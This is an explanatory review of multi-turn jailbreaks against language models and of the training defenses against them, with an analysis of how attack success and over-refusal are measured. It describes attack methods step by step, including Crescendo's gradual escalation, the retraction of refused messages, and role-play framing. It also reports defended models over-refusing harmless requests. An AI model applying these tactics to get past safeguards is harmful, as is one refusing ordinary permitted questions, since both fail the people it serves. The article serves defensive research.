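# Training language models to resist multi-turn jailbreaks, and how well it works

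## What multi-turn jailbreaks are and how defenses are measured

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers turn it into a chat assistant by training it further on examples of good answers. Part of this training, called safety training, teaches the model to refuse requests for harmful material, such as malicious code or instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce the material anyway. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker spreads the attempt over several messages, each of which often looks harmless on its own.

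Safety training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it is likely to refuse harmful requests. Most of this training has used single requests, partly because a developer can write a list of harmful requests once, pair each with a refusal and reuse the list on every new model. Conversations are harder to reuse. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) point out in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* that an attacker's later messages depend on how the particular model answered the earlier ones.

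Testing had the same bias. Conley and Chang (2026) observe in *Proprietary Problems* that HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests with a procedure for testing models on them, is single-turn by design. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that researchers had tested new defenses mainly against automated attacks in a single message. A defense could therefore get an excellent score without being tested in a multi-turn conversation.

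### Gradual escalation

The best-known multi-turn attack is Crescendo, which Russinovich and his co-authors developed at Microsoft. The attacker opens with a general question about the subject, then asks the model to build slightly on part of its reply. Suppose a model refuses to write a persuasive article for a false claim. The attacker might first ask what believers in the claim tend to say, then ask for a summary, then for the summary in another form. By the end, the attacker no longer needs to name the claim, because the model's own text already contains it. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) compares this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a large one.

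The Microsoft researchers studied the mechanism by trying to get Meta's Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. Their attack took three messages. The first two asked about the history of swearing and of the word itself, and the third asked for a paragraph using "it". They measured compliance as the chance that the model would begin its reply with "Sure" rather than "I", its usual opening for a refusal. The chance of compliance was 99.9% with all three messages and 17.3% without the first. When the third message named the word instead of saying "it", the chance fell below 1%, even though the first two messages were unchanged.

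That result comes from one task on one model from 2023, and the first word of a reply is only a proxy for the rest. But it is consistent with the idea that this model's refusals depended heavily on explicit wording, and that the model's own earlier text could replace that wording.

Russinovich and colleagues also automated the attack. A second language model, GPT-4 in their tests, reads each reply and writes the next message. If the target refuses, the tool deletes the refused message from the conversation and tries another phrasing, up to ten times. This keeps refusals out of the target's context, so a defense that relies on the model becoming warier after refusing once doesn't work against this attack.

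Human attackers use other tactics besides escalation. Li and colleagues collected 537 successful attacks by professional testers, who also obfuscated their requests, for example with unusual characters that look like ordinary letters, and hid their purpose until late in the conversation. Other attackers put the request inside a role-play, or reframe the same request after a refusal.

### Defenses in the weights and defenses around them

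A company that runs a chatbot can add protections around the model, such as a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's messages), filters that block certain inputs and outputs, or a second model that reads the conversation and can stop it. Circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and fine-tuning on attack conversations instead build protection into the model by changing its weights.

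Readers of test results can easily confuse a model's own resistance with the protection added by the defenses around it. When the Microsoft team ran Crescendo by hand against Google's Gemini chatbot, an output filter blocked the output on two of the ten tasks. The researchers repeated the attack through the programming interface, which lacked the filter, and the model produced the forbidden text. Surrounding defenses can also be weak. Russinovich and Salem report that two methods that attach ethical reminders to each prompt lowered Crescendo's success on some tasks, but the automated attack still succeeded in many cases.

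The weights matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A user who runs such a model locally can switch off every surrounding safeguard, as *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) explains, and what remains is whatever safety the developer trained in. (The same user could also retrain the model to remove its refusals. That is a different attack from a jailbreak, and resistance to one does not imply resistance to the other.)

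### How a test works

A tester starts with a list of harmful goals, often from HarmBench. An attacker, either a person or another language model, tries to achieve one goal by talking to the target model, whose replies each depend on the whole conversation so far. A budget limits how many turns the attacker gets, how many refused messages it may retract and rephrase, and how many times it may start over. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), for instance, reports 20 runs per goal, each with at most ten turns and ten retractions. A judge, also a person or a model, decides whether a reply achieved the goal. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of successes.

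The share of what, though? Some researchers count attempts. Others count goals, and mark a goal as lost if any attempt on it succeeded. The second number grows with the budget even if the attack gets no better. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each try has a *p* = 10% chance of success and tries are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The same model and attack could therefore have an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% in one paper and 65% in another.

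Against GPT-4, 56.2% of automated Crescendo runs succeeded, but 49 of the 50 goals (98%) were achieved at least once in ten runs. The formula gives only a rough estimate, because goals differ in difficulty. PAIR, an older automated attack, succeeded in 40% of its runs against GPT-4. If every goal had been equally hard, ten runs would have achieved over 99% of them. PAIR achieved 76%, so it failed every time on some goals and succeeded easily on others.

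Sampling many replies to a harmful request can work almost as often as a jailbreak. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 supposedly harmful requests with no attack, sampling 50 replies to each at a setting that makes the output very random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88% with about 50 tries. The judges were not identical, so the five-point difference means little, but repeated sampling alone clearly accounted for most of the apparent success of the jailbreak method.

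### Why results from different papers do not line up

Judges, like budgets, can make measurements unreliable. The Microsoft team found that GPT-4, acting as judge, sometimes rated a reply as fulfilling the task but still marked it as a failure because the content was unsafe. They added a second judge to catch such cases. Judges also sometimes make the opposite error, counting a vague or useless reply as harmful.

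Judge errors would matter less if they were the same for every model. Chouldechova and colleagues show what happens when they are not. Let α be the true success rate. The ASR that a tester should expect to measure is

(true positive rate) × α + (false positive rate) × (1 − α)

where the true positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and the false positive rate is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In their example two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured ASRs nevertheless come out at 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. This is a real concern for defenses, since training that changes how a model replies may also change how often a judge misreads the replies. It has happened with an ordinary model: Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of answering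 safely that two judges in one jailbreak study often scored as harmful.

The clearest measurement of how much these choices matter comes from Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*. They rebuilt five published multi-turn attacks in one framework and ran them on the same 159 HarmBench goals. First each attack had its original settings, with up to 50 exchanges with the target. Then all five had the same small budget: ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. Separately, the team compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule under which three judges had to agree. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, as percentages of goals, were these:

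| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| XTeaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |

On the original numbers Crescendo is the second weakest of the five. Under equal conditions it is the strongest. ActorBreaker lost more than half its success when it could no longer switch freely between approaches, and Foot-In-The-Door turned out to owe most of its score to a lenient judge. (Crescendo's small gain from a *smaller* budget is probably chance, and gives some idea of how noisy a test on 159 goals can be.)

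ASR also depends on how the attack is implemented. Zhang and colleagues replaced parts of Crescendo one at a time with parts from other attacks. Replacing the part that writes the messages weakened the attack most; the parts that repair a failed message or decide when to retry made less difference. They then combined Crescendo's message writing with XTeaming's repair and retry rules. The combination beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 target models, in several cases beating Crescendo by more than 20 percentage points. So when a paper reports that a defense holds against "Crescendo", readers need to know which implementation was used, which model wrote the messages and how many retries it had. A defense with a low ASR against one attacker may fail against a slightly better one.

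### How large the gap is

The network company Cisco has published two sets of measurements comparing single-turn and multi-turn attacks. The first comes from *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight open-weight models from eight developers. On average, 13.11% of single-turn attacks succeeded, compared with 64.21% of multi-turn attacks. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often against every model, with rates from 25.86% for Google's very small Gemma-3-1B-IT to 92.78% for Mistral Large-2.

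The gap is large, but the extra turns are not its only cause. For the single-turn test, the team sent each model 1,024 prompts drawn at random from Cisco's database. For the multi-turn test, it used 96 harmful goals and five strategies, including Crescendo, in conversations that averaged five to ten turns. The two tests therefore had different content, and only the multi-turn attacker could adapt to the model's replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, both wrote the attacks and scored the replies. The sample size is also unclear, because Chang and colleagues report a total of 499 conversations across all eight models, far too few to try every goal with every strategy on each model.

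*MultiBreak* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by comparing single adversarial prompts with conversations that have the same harmful intent. It finds that the advantage of conversations grows with the number of turns. This result calls for some caution because the paper groups goals by how many turns a successful attack needed, so the six-turn group may simply contain the goals on which shorter attacks fail.

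Cisco's second study, from May 2026, covers 15 closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's interface. Conley and Chang tested them without the system prompts or content filters a finished product would have. Multi-turn ASR ranged from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, the same Grok model's ASR was 43.47%. Some models that rarely failed against single-message attacks failed more often in conversation. ASR rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from 2.19% to 11.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

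But all three Amazon models had a lower ASR in conversation than on single messages, with Nova Lite's almost 35 points lower. So multi-turn attacks are not always the harder test, at least as Cisco ran them, and a good score on one kind of attack does not guarantee a good score on the other.

### Over-refusal

A model trained to refuse everything would have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. A well-defended model that still answers harmless requests could have the same score, because ASR covers only harmful goals. It doesn't measure over-refusal, which is how often a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process on a computer, or refuse a nurse who has a good reason to ask which dose of a drug is fatal.

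Multi-turn conversations make over-refusal worse. A student who asks about the causes of a war, then its weapons, then how one of them worked is escalating much like a Crescendo attacker, and nearly anyone who learns about a sensitive subject through follow-up questions does the same. A model trained on many examples of escalation that end in refusal could learn to refuse whenever a conversation becomes more specific. It would resist Crescendo very well but be frustrating to use, and a test of harmless single questions might not reveal the fault.

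Poorly chosen test requests can even reward over-refusal. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a jailbreak study whose 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the study's category for banned political activity, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. Models that refused the acceptable requests scored as safer than models that answered them.

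Judging a defense requires both its attack success rate (ASR) and its over-refusal rate, measured on the same model before and after the extra training. Suppose a defense cuts ASR from 60% to 10% but raises refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 30%. That might suit a system that handles dangerous biology, but few people would want it in a general assistant.

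## Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, tested by human attackers

Ordinary safety training mostly affects how an answer begins. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024) sent Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct 800 jailbreak prompts of six kinds. The model refused 480 times, and 478 of those refusals came within the first five tokens (words or pieces of words). If an attacker gets the model to start answering, it rarely stops to refuse.

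In 2024 several research groups tried to train models to keep resisting jailbreaks beyond the opening words. Two of their methods work on representations, the vectors of activations that a model computes for text at each layer, or stage of processing.

### Circuit breakers

Attackers can phrase a request for bomb-making instructions in many ways, but the instructions look much the same each time. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) therefore changed how the model represents harmful text to stop the model from continuing to write it, without targeting particular attacks. They called the general approach circuit breakers and their main version representation rerouting (RR).

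The training uses two data sets. The harmful set contains text that the model should become unable to produce. Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, so the researchers found it practical to delete the request and keep only the harmful answer, as if the model had already complied. The retain set contains text on which the model's behavior should not change: ordinary conversations, harmless questions that resemble harmful ones and, for Llama 3, correct refusals.

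The researchers run each text through a frozen copy of the original model and through the copy they are changing. Call the two representations of the text at a chosen layer *h*_old and *h*_new. On harmful text, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

ReLU(cos(*h*_old, *h*_new))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. On retained text, the loss is the distance between the two vectors, ‖*h*_old − *h*_new‖, so any change from *h*_old raises the loss.

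Suppose each representation had only two numbers, and the old representation of a harmful sentence was (1, 0). If the new one is (0.6, 0.8), the cosine between them is 0.6, and so is the loss. Further training might turn the new vector to (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the old one and has a loss of 0. Turning it further, to (−0.6, 0.8), would not lower the loss, because ReLU sets negative cosines to zero. For a sentence in the retain set, moving from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) would add a loss of about 0.89, the distance between the two points.

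Each representation in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers. Training starts with all the weight on the harmful-text loss and gradually moves weight to the other loss until the two are equal. Neither loss specifies what the model should write instead of the harmful text, and the model often writes gibberish.

In ten single-turn tests, nine of which used attacks, the method cut the average ASR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 38.1% to 3.8%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality, barely changed, but refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. The researchers also built Cygnet, a closed model that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. Its ASR was zero in every test except the one in which the attacker directly manipulates the vectors the model receives as input.

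There were already signs of limits. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, the protection was strongest within that category, so the choice of harmful text matters. They also state that they focused on single-turn conversations. (Other researchers soon found single-turn attacks that worked too, once they tailored them to the defense.)

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) still trains the model to refuse, but does so while a second process disturbs the model's activations. In the version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), each example consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Training alternates between two steps.

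The inner step leaves the model's weights alone. It searches for a perturbation δ, a set of numbers to add to the activations, that makes the harmful answer likely:

minimize over δ: *L*(harmful answer, given activations + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *L* is low when the model gives the answer a high probability. The bound ε keeps the perturbation small, since a large enough one could force almost any output. The outer step then holds δ fixed and changes the weights θ so that the model refuses anyway:

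minimize over θ: *L*(refusal, given activations + δ)

The perturbation stands in for an unknown jailbreak. Any prompt affects the model's output through its activations, so a model that refuses despite the worst small perturbation to them might also refuse despite an unfamiliar prompt. The researchers perturbed four layers, and only at the token positions of the request. To preserve the model's ordinary abilities, they also penalized changes in its predictions on harmless conversations.

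On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, latent adversarial training combined with a related method cut the success rate of PAIR, an automated attack, from 8.9% to 3.3%. The success rate of prefilling, where the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. The model still complied with 99.8% of a set of harmless requests, although the researchers counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which could miss an answer that just stopped. None of the attacks was a multi-turn conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues found the model relatively difficult to break by hand, but they found some prompts that worked.

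DeRTa (Decoupled Refusal Training), by Yuan and colleagues, works on the text of answers instead of representations. It trains the model to switch to a safe answer after a harmful beginning of random length, and to produce "sorry" at every position in a harmful answer.

### Professional attackers against four defended models

Li and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, had professional attackers test RR, LAT, DeRTa and Cygnet, all built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Most of the attackers had tested at least three other leading models before those models were released. They pursued 240 harmful goals from HarmBench through a chat window, without access to the models' internals.

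Up to three people attempted each goal, working independently for at most 30 minutes each. A second attacker tried if the first failed, and a third tried if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker, a human reviewer and then GPT-4o all accepted it. The researchers published the successful conversations as a data set called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ).

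For comparison, they ran six automated single-turn attacks and counted a goal as lost if any of the six achieved it. The ASRs below are percentages of goals:

| Defense | Human attackers | Best of six automated attacks | Average minutes per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 | 17.3 |
| DeRTa | 87.9 | 68.3 | 12.6 |
| Cygnet | 70.4 | 0.0 (makers' own tests) | 16.5 |

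Cygnet's zero comes from the paper by Zou and colleagues, because Li and colleagues did not run automated attacks on the closed model. The two teams may also have used different system prompts. Even so, the human result is striking, because people broke Cygnet on many more goals, although it had looked safer than RR in every single-turn attack its makers tried, apart from ties at zero.

The Cygnet figure is also conservative because the researchers counted only harmful answers given before the circuit breaker fired. Cygnet's public chat page ended the conversation at that point, but the API let the attackers continue. Counting the later harmful answers too would raise the ASR to 77.5%.

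Of the successful HarmBench attacks, 91.6% took more than one turn. Nobody asked the attackers to try using a single message, so this figure doesn't establish how many of the goals they could have achieved that way.

### Gibberish and refused questions

Li and colleagues also invited the attackers to comment on each defense. Only a few commented on each model, and their comments are impressions, but they describe drawbacks that the ASR doesn't measure.

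RR often produced gibberish when certain words came up. One gibberish reply spoiled the rest of the conversation, so the attacker had to go back or start again. Several attackers found that they could prevent this by avoiding those words. That suggests the training had tied the circuit breaker partly to vocabulary, so a careful attacker can get around it and an innocent user can set it off. One attacker described a virology version of the defense that could break down while explaining what doctors do, as soon as the answer mentioned disease.

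LAT tended to cut its answers short instead. It sometimes refused harmless questions, especially after it had refused a harmful one. It was then hard to bring back to normal conversation. An attacker who had tested several of the defenses wrote, "In my opinion, they're all TOO safe". Another complained that Cygnet refused to discuss simple, harmless things.

These complaints seem inconsistent with the low over-refusal the makers measured. One likely reason is that the makers tested separate requests, whereas the attackers spent half an hour at a time in conversations about dangerous subjects. MHJ has no test with harmless users, so it gives no over-refusal rate for any of the four models.

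The gibberish may also have improved RR's score, because each restart used up some of the attacker's 30 minutes. A malicious user outside the study would not have that time limit.

### The missing baseline

The gap between 8.3% and 51.7% may reflect more than the added turns, because the human attackers had other advantages. They could read each reply and adapt to it, up to three of them could try each goal, and they could send as many messages as they liked within the time limit. Some of the automated attacks, in turn, had the advantage of using the model's weights. Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison for these reasons.

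The judging also differed, but this probably made the success rates for human attacks too low. GPT-4o rejected about 6% to 12% of the human attacks that reviewers had approved, and the researchers dropped all of those.

Comparing the defenses with one another is only slightly safer. Different people worked on different models, with at least six per defense. In their comments, some attackers compared DeRTa with "the gibberish model" and some compared LAT with Cygnet, so attackers evidently carried experience from one defense to the next. RR's ASR could be lower partly because its attackers had not yet had that practice.

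The most serious gap is that nobody ran the human test on plain Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If the same attackers would have succeeded on 95% of goals against the undefended model, RR nearly halved their success, but if they would have succeeded on 55%, it did almost nothing. MHJ shows that all four defended models often fail against skilled people, but it does not measure how much any of the defenses helped. The only direct evidence is anecdotal and mixed. One attacker found LAT only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama 3, while others called it harder than most models they had worked with.

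### Replayed conversations and new attackers

Later researchers have used MHJ as a test set. The public version contains the attackers' messages but not the models' replies, which Li and colleagues removed for safety, along with many conversations about biology, chemistry and hacking. A tester can replay the messages in order to a new model, but a later message may respond to something that only the original model wrote, and no human attacker adapts when the new model refuses. Still, each of these conversations has already jailbroken a defended model once.

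*MultiBreak* includes such a replay on five ordinary models, scored by two AI judges. With one try per conversation, the judges put the ASR at 48.8% and 51.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a slightly newer model than the one in MHJ. They disagreed widely on other models. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 40.2% and 70.1%, so the judges disagreed about which of the two models was safer. With ten tries per conversation, Llama's ASR rose to about 80% with either judge.

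In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues) replayed MHJ on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after several kinds of training, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Without this added training, the model gave unsafe answers to 62.0% of the conversations. X-Boundary, a descendant of circuit breakers that the researchers trained on multi-turn attacks, lowered the rate to 48.0%. Their best model, which states a decision about safety before it answers, gave unsafe answers to 28.9%.

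The same X-Boundary model did far better against automated attacks whose goals came from the same source as its training goals, cutting the ASR from 45.5% to 2.1%. In the human conversations, the training prevented fewer than a quarter of the successes, even though no human was present to adapt the attacks. Training also increased refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, from 10.0% to 16.8% with X-Boundary and to 21.6% with the researchers' best model.

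Ma and colleagues classify MHJ as a test of unfamiliar attacks, but two of the five kinds of attack in their training data imitate tactics that Li and colleagues had described. The improvements on MHJ may therefore overstate how well the models would handle new tactics. Neither replay includes RR, LAT or DeRTa, so the improvements are evidence about newer methods.

*IH-Challenge* (2026), a project on teaching models which instructions take priority when they conflict, used new human attackers to test OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini with and without this extra training. The paid attackers, who refined their attempts, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained version, despite making more attempts per task against the latter. MHJ lacked this kind of comparison. However, the result doesn't transfer to circuit breakers or LAT, because the attackers were trying to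 make the model break priority rules and the tasks came from the same collection as the training.

### Why circuit breakers miss a gradual attack

Rerouting should work against any attack if a harmful answer has the same representation however the attacker obtained it. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues examined that assumption by using Crescendo, the gradual attack, against plain Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the RR version that Zou and colleagues released.

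Circuit breakers reduced the success rate of automated Crescendo from 64.2% to 54.2%. This was a much smaller drop than in single-turn tests, where the rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%.

The measurement is also imprecise. Even if all 20 runs counted on each of the ten goals, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 percentage points, so the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 20 points. Some runs seem to have gone unscored, because the ASR against RR on one goal, a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, was 7.1%. That fits one success in about 14 runs, but 20 scored runs could not produce it. This goal alone accounts for about 40% of the average gap between the models. On another goal, converting a firearm to automatic fire, the RR model did worse than the plain one.

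Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the AI judge did not always apply their definition of success, so for a closer look they carried out five successful attacks on the RR model by hand. They kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how many of the earlier turns came before it, so any change in the model's representations of it had to come from the context.

To read the representations, the team trained probes, small classifiers that take the representation of one token and predict whether it came from the harmful set or the retain set. On single-turn text the probes were right 99.7% of the time for the plain model and 99.9% for the RR model. (The researchers appear to have split their data by token. If so, the test tokens could come from the same answers as the training tokens, which makes high accuracy easier to reach.)

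As the researchers added earlier turns, the probes tended to label less of the final answer as harmful. Adding just one earlier exchange usually caused a sharp drop. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same material, the share labeled harmful rose again, although the answer had not changed.

This could explain the human results. RR learned to disrupt representations like those of openly harmful text. By the end of a gradual conversation, the harmful answer is represented more like ordinary text, so RR doesn't disrupt it. If that is right, a natural remedy is to add multi-turn conversations to the harmful set, and X-Boundary is one attempt to do this.

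When the researchers pasted an entire conversation into a single user message, the probes gave almost the same readings, so the division into turns seems to matter less than the content. The researchers also blocked the final answer from drawing on the model's own earlier replies. In some conversations, the probes then labeled more of the answer as harmful. In others, the readings hardly changed, which suggests that the attacker's innocent wording was the main reason the probes had not labeled more of those answers as harmful.

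Five conversations are a small sample, and all of them used Crescendo. Bullwinkel and colleagues also question how well their probes measure the model's representation of harmfulness. The probes were trained on single exchanges, so their results may reflect some other difference between long conversations and the training text, perhaps length alone. Testing the probes on openly harmful conversations of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

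## Fine-tuning on multi-turn attack conversations

Training a model on multi-turn attacks requires many examples, and human-written ones are too scarce. Each successful attack in MHJ took a professional about 15 minutes, so researchers have used language models to write attacks instead.

Researchers run an automated attacker against a model, keep the conversations in which the attacker gets a harmful answer, and replace that answer with a refusal. They then train on a mix of these and ordinary conversations, so that the trained model doesn't learn to refuse whenever a conversation gets long.

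The most common way to do this is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on example conversations with the desired answers. If *x* is the conversation so far and *y*₊ the refusal, the loss is −log π(*y*₊ | *x*), where π is the probability that the model gives to that answer. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also makes use of the harmful answer, *y*₋. Its loss is

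−log σ( β [ log(π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)) − log(π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)) ] )

Here π₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the original model, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant the researchers choose. Before training, both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the bracket becomes log 4, about 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63.

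### Three datasets

*LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeMTData. The paper's attack, first called ActorAttack and later ActorBreaker, starts from a person, book or organization connected with the harmful goal and asks a series of questions that lead to that goal. The attacker model writes the whole series in advance by guessing the target's replies. An optional step rewrites questions that the target refuses.

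The researchers attacked a DeepSeek chat model using 600 harmful requests from the circuit-breaker training set, which had no overlap with HarmBench. A judge model located the first harmful answer in each conversation, and the researchers replaced that answer with a refusal. This produced 1,680 training dialogues, which they mixed with twice as many ordinary ones.

Supervised fine-tuning on this mixture cut the attack's success rate against Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 78% to 32%. Using only 500 of the dialogues cut it to 34%, so more than tripling the data lowered it by just two more points. The model's score on grade-school math problems fell from 77.9% to 75.5% with 500 dialogues and to 73.3% with all of them. Its score on short programming tasks fell from 58.5% to 55.5% and then to 52.4%. None of the four benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used measures over-refusal.

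Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Red Queen*, used DPO instead. In their attack, the user poses as someone trying to prevent a crime that another person is planning, and asks what the plan might look like. The researchers had Llama-3.1-70B turn a template into 40 scripts, with the user as a police officer, a priest, a relative and so on, and inserted harmful actions from 14 categories. For the training set, Red Queen Guard, they took 20 conversations in which the attack succeeded for every combination of script and category, 11,200 in total. Llama-3.1-70B supplied the rejected answers. The preferred answers came from Llama-3.1-405B, which was instructed to explain why the act is illegal and to respond to the user's supposed job or relationship.

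The ASR fell from 37.9% to 1.3% on the 70B model and from 50.2% to 0.1% on the 405B model, with almost no change in reasoning or instruction-following scores. The test was easy, though, because its conversations were new combinations from the same collection of scripts, so a model could do well just by recognizing the script. Jiang and colleagues also didn't test harmless versions, such as a worried teacher asking which warning signs to look for in a student.

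Adding about 11,500 pairs from a widely used set of human safety judgments to the training data weakened the protection. The 70B model's attack success rate was 26.0% with these pairs and 1.3% without them. The researchers suspect that the human judgments were inconsistent and taught the model a somewhat different goal.

The largest of the three datasets is XGuard-Train, introduced in *X-Teaming* by Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025). The X-Teaming attack divides the work among several models. A planner generates different characters and storylines for each goal, an attacker carries on the conversation, and a verifier scores every reply from 1 to 5. If the score drops, an optimizer rewrites the last message. If a plan runs out without success, the planner can extend it. The team generated about 30,000 conversations from 10,000 harmful requests in 13 categories, then replaced the harmful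 answers with refusals. The conversations average about five turns, the same as in SafeMTData, but their characters and approaches vary much more.

### Four objectives on the same attacks

*X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the attacks in SafeMTData to compare four training methods: SFT, DPO, circuit breakers, and gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse to make harmful answers less likely. SFT needs only the refusals. The other three need harmful answers, which the researchers collected by sending the SafeMTData questions to DeepSeek's chat model.

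They tested the models with the ActorAttack questions, which they replayed without adapting them, with Red Queen scripts, and with an automated Crescendo in which GPT-3.5 wrote the messages. To measure over-refusal they used XSTest and PHTest, another set of harmless requests that look suspicious. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in percent, including the team's own method, X-Boundary:

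| Training | ActorAttack ASR | Red Queen ASR | Crescendo ASR | XSTest over-refusal | PHTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 25.0 | 34.0 | 6.8 | 13.7 |
| SFT | 19.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 27.2 | 57.3 |
| DPO | 17.5 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 41.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.5 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 35.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 23.6 | 52.0 |
| X-Boundary | 16.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 28.7 |

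SFT, DPO and circuit breakers all cut ActorAttack's success rate by at least two thirds. But all three also made the model refuse at least 41% of the harmless requests in PHTest, and SFT made it refuse more than half. Lu and colleagues argue that over-refusal on this scale makes the low attack success rates hard to trust, because the models may be refusing anything that seems suspicious.

The increase in over-refusal varies a lot between models. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, gradient ascent raised PHTest refusals from 5.6% to 85.3% and still left the ActorAttack success rate at 38.0%. DPO reached the same attack success rate with PHTest refusals at 32.3%.

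Both over-refusal sets in the table consist of single questions. Lu and colleagues didn't test harmless conversations that gradually become more specific, so fine-tuning could increase over-refusal more than the table shows.

### The separation loss

Lu and colleagues trace the over-refusal to the representations. In their plots, the representations of harmless questions about, say, the health effects of a drug overlap with those of harmful text, so training that disrupts the one disrupts the other. X-Boundary keeps the two losses of circuit breakers, one that changes the representation of harmful text and one that preserves the rest, and adds a third:

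ReLU(cos(*h*_new(refusal), *h*_old(harmless answer)))

This loss reaches zero once the model's representation of a refusal is perpendicular to the original representation of a helpful answer to a suspicious-looking but harmless question. The aim is to push harmful text away from such answers. The loss uses refusals as a stand-in for harmful text, on the reasoning that harmful text tends to end up near refusals during this training.

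X-Boundary matched the attack success rate of ordinary circuit breakers on ActorAttack and Crescendo. It refused 28.7% of PHTest prompts, down from 52.0% with ordinary circuit breakers but still twice the original model's rate. On XSTest, it refused 8.4%, close to the original model's 6.8%.

The new loss explains only part of the improvement. X-Boundary was also trained on up to 500 harmless but suspicious-looking questions with helpful answers, which the four other methods did not get. When the researchers added just these examples to ordinary circuit breakers on Llama, PHTest refusals fell from 52.0% to 35.3%. Adding the separation loss lowered them to 28.7%, so most of the improvement on PHTest came from the data. SFT or DPO might have gained from the same examples. However, Lu and colleagues found that the ASR rises with the number of these examples, so adding ever more of them is not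 a solution.

### Did circuit breakers lack the right data or the right objective?

The original circuit breakers may have done poorly in conversations because their training data contained no multi-turn attacks. Or rerouting representations may be the wrong way to stop such attacks, whatever the data.

Lu and colleagues trained circuit breakers on Llama with and without the SafeMTData material, and the ActorAttack success rate was 16.5% with it and 36.5% without it. Ren and colleagues had found a similar drop, from 28.0% to 16.5%. With the data included, the choice between SFT, DPO and circuit breakers changed the ActorAttack success rate by only three points, so on this model the data mattered more than the training objective. But the data also doubled refusals on PHTest, from 26.0% to 52.0%, so some of the gain may come from the model refusing more often in general.

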